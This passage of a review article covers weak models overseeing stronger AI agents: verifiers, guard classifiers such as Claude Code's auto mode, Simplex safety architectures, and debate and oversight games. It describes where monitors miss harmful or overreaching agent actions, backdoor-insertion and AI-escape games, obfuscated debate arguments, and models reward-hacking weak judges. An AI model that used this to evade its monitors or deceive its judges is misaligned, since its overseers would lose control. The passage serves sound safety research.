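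Training improved both the verifier's verdicts and its feedback. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of answers, the answers the trained one accepted were right three to five times as often. To measure the feedback separately, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with correct ones. Even then, the untrained verifier's comments added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and training added another 3.2.

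The choice of problems favoured the verifier. A model that fails more than 80% of its attempts gives few correct answers, so even a high disruption rate would have lowered accuracy only slightly. The capability gap was also modest, since all the models came from the same family and the steered model had only 8 billion weights. Wu and Raghunathan point out that Qwen3-8B with its trained 8B verifier outperformed Qwen3-32B, which solved 17.8%. But the 32B model had one attempt at each problem and the 8B model had up to 20 revisions, so this does not show that a verifier achieves the same result with less compute.

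The steered model also has to be able to use feedback. For the same number of solutions, revising with feedback generally beat picking an accepted answer from independent attempts. The exception was a version of Qwen3-8B trained only to get its first answer right, which used feedback poorly and did better with independent attempts.

### How agents react to wrong feedback

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more capable agent would ignore bad feedback, using search results instead of critiques. Their agents answered questions from HotPotQA and judged factual claims from FEVER, with eight steps for each task. The search tool returned correct results, nothing useful, or passages from the wrong pages. HotPotQA scores measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the right one, and FEVER scores are the percentage of claims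 judged correctly.

| | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotPotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

Both agents did far worse with misleading results than with none, and GPT-4o's performance fell even more than the 7B model's. With misleading results, GPT-4o used 7.8 of its eight steps on average, so it probably kept searching until it ran out, whereas with no results it often answered from memory. Something similar happened to MiniMax when a critic kept interrupting it. The misleading passages stopped the agents from using what they knew, whether or not the agents believed them.

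An occasional error did much less damage. When only the first search result was misleading, the 7B model still scored 39.1, and GPT-4o was also fairly robust to a single bad result. A small critic that is sometimes wrong may therefore be tolerable if the agent can get better information afterwards, but one that makes the same mistake every time could be worse than no critic.

Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable recovered only 1 to 6 points. The agents often expressed doubt but kept following bad evidence, and in the 7B model more hedging was associated with more failures. Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the results if they disagreed. It raised Qwen's score by up to 5.9 points but lowered an 8B Llama model's by up to 4.8. Rejecting bad information helps only if the agent has something better to use, and that Llama model scored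 only 2.9 without search results.

Wrong verdicts in mathematics do less harm than wrong evidence, at least to some models. A model that doubts the feedback can redo a calculation, but it can't work out a fact it never knew. When Tu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini in every round that its answer was correct, its AIME score fell only from 93.3% to 90.0%. The same feedback lowered o4-mini's score from 91.1% to 73.3%.

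### Warnings drawn from small models' mistakes

A small model's mistakes can also help a larger model. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) had small models answer about 15,000 mathematics questions, then had GPT-4o mini label the mistakes and critique each one. When a larger model receives a new question, its prompt includes up to five of these mistakes with their critiques. The best version chooses them from the kinds of mistake the small models make most often. The larger model gets this advice before it starts work, but the method, like checking, depends on knowing where an answer is likely to go wrong.

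| MATH, % correct | Five worked examples | Vote over five attempts | Five critiqued mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.8 | 64.8 | 67.2 |

The method matched or beat voting and needed only one attempt from the larger model. With the 72B model, its lead over voting was statistically significant on MATH but not on any of the other four benchmarks individually.

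The method works because models in the same family tend to make the same kinds of mistake. The combined ranking of mistakes from three small Qwen models correlated at 0.91 with the 72B model's ranking, compared with 0.46 for a ranking from small Llama models. Critiques from the other family still helped, but less. Much of the benefit depended on choosing the right mistakes. On four benchmarks, the 72B model averaged 56.8% with ordinary worked examples, 57.8% when the labels on the mistakes were shuffled, and 59.9% with the full method.

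The small models only provide the mistakes, which GPT-4o mini then interprets. The baselines are also surprisingly low. Without examples, Qwen2.5-32B scored 42.1% on MATH in these tests, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.6% in the RL of Thoughts experiments. Some of the gain may come from correcting a poor prompt, and a user with a better prompt would not see that part of it.

### Tests, tools and references

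A checker is limited by its own understanding when it would have to solve the problem to find the error. It can notice a contradiction or a missed instruction in work it could not have produced, but an orderly solution with one false assumption may look correct to it. GPT-5 mini seems to have reached this limit on OmniMath. A checker can find more errors if it gets the missing knowledge from a source other than its own judgment.

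Tests can do this for programs. Tu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 feedback from a model, an outside check, or both. The outside check ran tests on code and compared mathematical answers with the answer key.

| Best accuracy in 20 rounds, % | Model feedback | Outside check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, coding | 57.8 | 78.1 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| OmniMath | 50.5 | 74.5 | 73.5 |

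The outside check was much more useful than the model's comments on all three benchmarks. Adding the comments to the check helped further on the first two but not on OmniMath, which had the hardest problems. A model may be able to explain a failure it could not have detected, as long as the problem is not too far beyond its ability.

Tests have error rates too. On LiveCodeBench, the models could use only the public tests, and a program that passes those can still fail the private ones. Feedback from the public tests gave an average score of 74.5% over several models, slightly less than the 75.7% from the models' own feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback, points out that a model can receive an accurate error message and still misidentify which part of its work caused the error. The survey also notes that this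 kind of feedback works only where a reliable outside check exists.

A checker that lacks a fact needs a way to look it up. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching, most of the models Tu and colleagues tested did worse with their own feedback than with none. More reflection could not supply facts they didn't have. A critic with access to search might do better, but it would depend on the quality of the search results, as Zhang and colleagues' agents did.

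The checker needs reference solutions only during training. In Wu and Raghunathan's method, it learns from solved problems without a stronger model as teacher, which is an advantage over ExecTune for anyone supervising the most capable model available. The trained verifier worked on new problems, after the team had removed any that closely resembled the training set. But the new problems were about as hard as the training problems and also had known answers. Nobody has tested whether a verifier trained this way can find flaws in solutions to problems harder than any in its training set.

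## Small models that approve or block an agent's actions

A guard judges each of an agent's actions before the software runs it, whereas a verifier judges finished answers. In the hotel example, a guard that stops the agent from deleting three failing tests only has to recognise that deleting tests is off limits. Unlike an advisor, it doesn't have to diagnose the failures, work out how to repair the dates or generate a good next step, because it only approves or blocks the step the agent has proposed. But a guard mainly prevents damage and does little to make the agent better at its task.

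### Simplex and shielding

Engineers used simple systems to keep complex ones safe long before language models. The computer scientist Lui Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose an engineer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a faster one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or alter items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct even if the fast program fails.

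Software often can't tell whether an aircraft steering command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture instead makes an easier check, whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command. If so, the command goes ahead; otherwise, the trusted controller takes over. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should keep the plane within the range of conditions that a backup, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

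The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn in 2016 and the plane went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up. The system only has to detect when it is almost too late to pull up, and doesn't need to be able to fly the mission.

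*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in two litres a second. Opening it could therefore add six litres, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The agent makes every other choice itself and can learn to save energy.

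Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking safety in this way gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex. This is an unusually strong result for a weak overseer because the capability gap stops mattering, but it depends on a safe region that someone can specify and check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this region as the acceptable states from which the trusted controller can keep the system in the region forever. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is already outside the region, even though it has not hit anything yet. Finding the region requires a model of how the system behaves, and the guarantee fails if that model is wrong. Even for physical machines, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safe switching is limited by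 how well engineers can describe the region.

A coding agent does not meet these conditions. Nobody has a complete model of what a shell command might do, and no sensor measures what the user wanted. The fallback is often simple, since refusing a command usually leaves everything as it was. But stopping halfway through a database migration may not be safe. Developers therefore use a guard model's judgment where Simplex would use a proof, so safety is not guaranteed and depends on how often the guard is wrong.

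### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides instead. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whatever model the agent used, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, so it could judge an agent running on Opus, Anthropic's more capable line. By November 2026, the usual default was Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, and Anthropic's servers did the review in some sessions. Sonnet is a mid-range general model that follows a long prompt, so auto mode is better evidence about using a weaker model to check an agent than about using a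 small model trained for the job.

The classifier checks most actions, including shell commands and web requests, but not file reads and edits inside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to persuade it to approve something, or the results of tool calls, because they might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier missed more overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

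The review has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about anything the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the first stage missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%. The second stage therefore cancelled about 95% of the first stage's wrong flags and 11% of its correct ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the two together missed 5.7%.

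After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A wrong block therefore usually leads to only one retry.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with people. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

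Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A stress test with deliberately unclear permissions gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, and wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 other actions. Judging from the totals, 51 of the misses were actions that skip the classifier. The classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did review.

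### Guard models with a few billion weights

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to check each tool call before it runs. A data generator wrote runs in which a simulated agent did something unsafe at a known step. It then gave the same histories safe endings, in which the agent declined the risky action or found another way to do the task. Because the histories matched, the guard had to learn to judge the action. The generator also wrote harmless runs with the same tools, so that the guard would not treat a particular tool as a sign of danger. As with ExecTune's guide, a stronger model helped, in this case GPT-5.4, which wrote the explanations that StepGuard first learned to imitate.

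After this imitation stage, the guard was too strict. It judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The team then used a version of GRPO that gives more weight to whichever group the guard is currently judging less accurately. This changed its accuracy to 86.4% on unsafe examples and 78.4% on safe ones.

In live tests, StepGuard protected an agent with 35 billion weights, only about 3 billion of which are used for each token. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, hide hostile instructions in the material the agent reads. The guard cut successful attacks by 77% on average, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. A guard trained with plain GRPO stopped slightly more attacks, but the agent's completion rate was 5.4 points lower on AgentDojo and 6.7 points lower on AgentDyn than with the balanced version.

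StepGuard reduced the agent's completion of harmless tasks much more on AgentHarm, which includes openly harmful requests. Completion fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, so the agent lost at least a quarter of the harmless work it would have completed without StepGuard. The agent's score on harmful tasks fell from 22.8 to 3.4.

Training mattered more than size on two sets of recorded tool calls, where StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a 397B Qwen model and 81.3% for GPT-5.4. Some of the benefit also extended to sources of risk left out of training. When trained on only two of the eight sources, StepGuard judged 74.9% of cases from the other six correctly, compared with 49.6% before training and 76.8% when trained on all eight.

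In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained another small guard, TS-Guard, and compared it with existing models on 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to filter harmful text, missed most of the harmful actions. Such actions are often ordinary commands used in the wrong context, with no offensive wording. GPT-4o caught every harmful action but would also have blocked most of the harmless ones.

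| Guard | Test | Harmful actions missed, % | Harmless actions blocked, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage | Real use at Anthropic | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Auto mode, both stages | Real use at Anthropic | 17 | 0.4 |
| Auto mode, both stages | Unclear permissions | 81 | 20 |
| StepGuard, 4B | Recorded agent runs | 14 | 22 |
| TS-Guard, 7B | AgentDojo steps | 11 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | AgentDojo steps | 78 | 4 |
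| GPT-4o | AgentDojo steps | 0 | 62 |

The AgentDojo rates for harmless actions are derived from the published accuracy and recall. Rows with different tests are not comparable, because borderline cases produce far more errors than ordinary work. StepGuard misjudged 22% of safe examples in the recorded tests but caused the agent to fail few additional tasks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, presumably because most steps there were easier to judge.

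Mou and colleagues also found that telling the agent why an action looks unsafe and letting it continue working reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and helped agents under attack complete about 10% more of their ordinary tasks. A refusal with a reason is partly advice, so its value depends on the guard's explanation as well as its verdict.

A developer can also give a small model a narrower job. *Mini Me v2.2.0* (k33g, 2026) describes an agent that uses a 3B model to judge whether each shell command only reads information. If the model is at least 90% sure that it does, the command runs. Otherwise, the agent asks the user as usual. The model can remove requests for permission but can't block commands, so it does damage only when it confidently mistakes a command that changes something for one that only reads. k33g gives examples of this working but no error rates.

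### Rare harm and long runs

Harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, so most of the actions that even an accurate guard blocks are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the guard misses 20% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 8 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so about 7% of the actions it blocks are harmful. Auto mode's published rates are 17% for missed harmful actions and 0.4% for wrongly blocked harmless ones. At those rates, the guard would block about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, and about 17% of the blocked actions would be harmful.

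The share of blocked actions that are harmful falls as the agent improves. If a better agent attempts only one harmful action in 10,000, the first guard still blocks 100 harmless actions and on average stops less than one harmful one. Anyone who reviews the blocks will find almost nothing but false alarms and may begin to approve the blocked actions out of habit. The guard may still be worth having if the one harmful action would have been a disaster.

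Wrong blocks also add up over a long run. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, the chance that it never interrupts a run of 200 harmless actions is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. At 0.4%, the chance is 45%. For nine in ten such runs to finish without an interruption, the rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one action in 1,900. These figures assume errors are independent. Errors probably cluster around certain commands, so some runs have several interruptions and others none.

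The same arithmetic applies to reports from real use. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if the classifier reviewed 26 actions per session, its 0.4% rate of wrong blocks would produce that figure even if no agent ever attempted anything dangerous. The number of blocks is weak evidence of safety unless someone checks how many were right.

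### Where a guard's understanding runs out

Some actions are harmless alone but harmful together. The agent repairing the hotel's site might export the guest list to a file while looking for the fault, and later change a setting that makes everything in that file's folder public. A guard that judges each step separately could approve both, because neither step exposes the list by itself. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat a chain of commands as one action and, when the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, to examine what the script does. These instructions help with combinations that someone has foreseen.

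Approving an action before it starts also can't catch harm that develops while the action is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of explicit rules for robots in simulation. The system stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. But when conditions changed during an action, unsafe operation continued in 22.2% of cases despite monitoring.

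Other actions need expert knowledge to judge. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent meant to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught this, but a guard that couldn't identify what the role allowed would probably have missed it. A stronger agent working in a specialised field could propose many commands like this, and none of the published error rates measure how a guard's misses change as the agent becomes more capable.

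Sometimes a guard's mistakes come more from missing information than from a lack of skill. A command that discards unsaved changes is harmless if there are none, so Claude Code now checks for them and passes the result to the classifier. After tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic made a series of improvements, mainly by supplying more context of this sort. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a setup that can undo a command if the guard blocks it. This could let a guard examine a command's effects instead of predicting them, but only when software can reverse those effects.

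Unclear permission seems to be the hardest problem for auto mode. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might do so by overwriting the code's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't clearly allow it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

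Model size may matter more for judging authorisation than for other parts of a guard's job. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guards change their verdict when the same operation has different authorisation. In one set of 24 pairs of cases, a 9B Qwen model judged both cases correctly in 4 pairs, and a 27B Qwen model did so in 23. The set is small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

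The rules in Anthropic's *permission modes* make the classifier's decision easier by requiring specific permission from the user. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. A general "you can force-push" is not enough. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, but the classifier may lose such an instruction when the software shortens a long session. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a fixed pattern that the software matches without using a model. As with Simplex, the guarantee covers only what someone specified in advance.

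## Games that measure oversight as the capability gap grows

A guard that checks an agent's commands mostly has to catch mistakes, because the agent is usually trying to do what the user asked. Scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise stronger systems, also has to account for the possibility that the stronger system is working against its supervisor.

An advisor that raises an agent's average score is useful even if it can't tell whether a particular answer is right. An overseer, however, has to judge particular pieces of work correctly, and the stronger model may have produced that work because it expected the overseer to misjudge it. When a trusted weaker model monitors an untrusted stronger one, the weaker model has to notice harm that the stronger one may be hiding. The steering experiments do not test this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated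 AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence on these protocols comes from experiments and proofs.

### Four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an adversary, which they call Houdini. They had 14 chat models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, play both roles against one another in four games:

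- Mafia: five villagers, all overseers, try to identify the one killer among them through discussion and votes.
- Debate: two adversaries argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer picks an answer.
- Backdoor Code: the adversary alters a program so that it passes its tests but fails on one secretly chosen input, and the overseer inspects the code.
- Wargames: the adversary plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the company's monitor. Another model narrates what happens over five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

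The team rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary in each game. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the adversary's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

If the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. If the adversary leads by 400 points, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins 1/(1 + 10) of the games, or about 9%. The overseer wins about 24% of the games when the lead is 200 points, and about 1% when it is 800.

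These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They then modelled skill at a game, $E$, as a function of general capability, $g$:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

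Below $g_1$, a model can't really play, so small gains in capability don't help. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general capability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$, the model plays as well as anyone can, like a perfect tic-tac-toe player, who always draws against another perfect player. The team found all three stretches in a simple counting game in which players add between 1 and 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. For the oversight games, they kept only the parts of the curve that the data supported.

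### Why the slopes matter

A 400-point gap in general capability can correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in skill at a game. Suppose an overseer and an adversary of equal general capability are evenly matched at a game, and the adversary then gains 400 points of general capability. If the adversary's slope is 0.5, it gains 200 points of skill at the game and the overseer wins 24% of the time, but if the slope is 1, it gains 400 points and the overseer wins 9% of the time.

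The slopes also determine what happens when both sides improve. Suppose each side gains another 400 general points, so the general gap stays the same. With an overseer slope of 1 and an adversary slope of 0.5, the overseer catches up and wins half the games. With the slopes reversed, the gap in skill grows to 600 points and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 9% to 3%. As AI advances, a game therefore becomes safer if overseers improve at it faster than adversaries do, and more dangerous if they improve more slowly.

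| Game | Overseer's skill as capability rises | Adversary's skill as capability rises | Oversight succeeds at a general gap of 400, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4 |

In Debate, the flat curve for adversaries is probably due to the rules. One model argues for the wrong answer and another for the right one, so greater capability makes both more persuasive.

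Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes. More capable models more often wrote a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. The steep slope therefore mostly reflects programming skill, and it could level off once every model can write a working backdoor. The game also scores overseers only on programs that contain a backdoor, so an overseer that called every program suspicious would always win, even though it would be useless as a real code reviewer.

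Wargames has favourable slopes but the lowest success rate, because success also depends on the starting levels. If adversaries begin far ahead, overseers have to improve a lot to catch up.

### Nested oversight

The success rates in the table account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees a still stronger one. Oversight may be easier across several small capability gaps than across one large one, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

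Splitting the capability gap into steps can help a great deal when the game favours overseers. Suppose both slopes are 1 and an overseer has a 600-point advantage in skill over an adversary of equal general capability. Against an adversary 1,000 general points stronger, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If the gap is split into five steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 10 games out of 11. The chance that all five win is $(10/11)^5$, or 62%.

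Without that advantage, extra steps make oversight less likely to succeed. If each side would win half the time at equal capability, an overseer facing a 400-point gap wins 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps gives a 24% chance of success at each step, and a 6% chance that both succeed.

Engels and colleagues got low success rates at a general capability gap of 400 points, even with the best number of steps for each game. Debate's 51.7% is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other three games, random play almost never wins. Success rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger, and Debate's approaches 50%.

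These numbers are rough estimates. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the team never observed a 400-point gap and instead extrapolated from the fitted lines. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, which is an imperfect guide to capability. The adversaries were ordinary models prompted to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do much better. The models are also several generations old, and the calculation assumes that none of the curves levels off at higher capability.

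The nested oversight calculation assumes that a win is enough to make the stronger model a trustworthy overseer for the next step, which the games don't test. A villager who identifies the killer doesn't make that player honest. The steps may also depend on one another, because a model that deceived its overseer could then approve a stronger model that shares its aims. If oversight had to succeed with each new generation of AI, even a small risk of failure would add up. At a 5% chance of permanent failure each time, the chance of still having control falls below half after 14 generations.

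### Judges that get help from a stronger model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines debate in more detail, using newer models. A strong model answers a problem, a second copy of it agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The paper compares this with a version in which the strong model defends its answer without a critic. It scores judges by macro-F1 (here from 0 to 100), which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers. The two Gemini models and the two Claude models worked on visual logic puzzles, and the others on competitive programming.

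| Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone, % | Judge solves alone, % | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

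A judge that could solve only one puzzle in eight still gained a lot from the critic, so a large gap in solving problems does not rule out useful help. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs with no clear gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judges also did less checking of their own. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases. When it reached a correct verdict with a critic, it had done so in only 16% to 31% of cases, and it mostly summarised the arguments.

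For the large Qwen pair, the judge scored 66.1 when it read only the answer, 69.2 when the strong model also defended the answer, and 83.3 with debate. It scored 84.6 with a single critique, so the later rounds added nothing. A 122B judge, the same size as the debaters, scored 80.1 alone but only 83.7 with debate. Part of the smaller judge's gain from debate also came from a prompt that made it too suspicious when it worked alone. With a simpler prompt, it scored 74.6 alone and 84.7 with debate.

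In the three pairs that gained, the judges' scores ended within three points of the critic's, so the judges were mostly passing on the critic's verdict after some checking. This is useful if the critic is honest, as it was here, since it was free to agree with right answers and object to wrong ones. These results are weaker evidence about a critic acting to get a wrong answer accepted, because that critic could agree with the answer.

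In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Correct before the debate, % | Correct after the debate, % |
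|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, the smallest of these models, ended slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so it lost its initial advantage over chance during the debate. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 began with almost the same accuracy and moved in opposite directions, which suggests that a judge's initial accuracy alone is a poor predictor of whether debate will help it.

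The result for people is encouraging but weaker than the paper's title implies. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the group began below chance. A debate that only left people unsure would have raised their accuracy towards 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would be too few to distinguish 57.6% accuracy from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

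Weak judges may do better if the strong models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements step by step for the judge to read. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The stronger judges could apparently learn from conflict that the weakest one found hard to follow. But if both models want to mislead the judge, cooperation gives up some of the protection that opposing interests provide.

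### Can structure make up for weakness?

The theoretical case for debate is that a judge doesn't need to understand a whole argument if an opponent points out where it fails. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation. The other either accepts the calculation or disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step.

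For a calculation made of $s$ simple logical steps, the judge has to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. With a million steps, Bob needs about 20 bits to name one of them, and the judge reads three more: the step's result and its two inputs. The total is 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one. If Alice has cheated anywhere, Bob can win by naming the first false step. If she hasn't, every step he could name will pass the check. The judge's weakness hardly matters, much as the safety check in a Simplex system gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex.

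The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake. Real debaters may not be able to. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a dishonest debater who splits a false claim into many parts, exactly one of which is wrong, so that neither debater can feasibly find the wrong one. For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. In the paper's remedy, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, so he no longer has to name the wrong one.

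The judge also has to be right about the small question that remains. Voudouris objects in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Using many judges can help if their mistakes are fairly independent, but voting can amplify a bias they share. Carro and colleagues found something similar among AI judges. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, whereas discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The UK AI Security Institute, which funds and carries out research on debate, also treats systematic human error as a weak point in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

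A debater can manipulate a judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that a debater can often win with any of several accurate arguments and choose among them to influence what else the judge learns. The bias in each round can be too small to affect the verdict but still add up over a long debate. For example, a model asked whether a design is safe could answer correctly while selecting facts that make its own continued use seem necessary.

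### What happens when a model learns to fool its judge

Training is a harder test of a weak judge, because the stronger model makes thousands of attempts and learns from those the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics with a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

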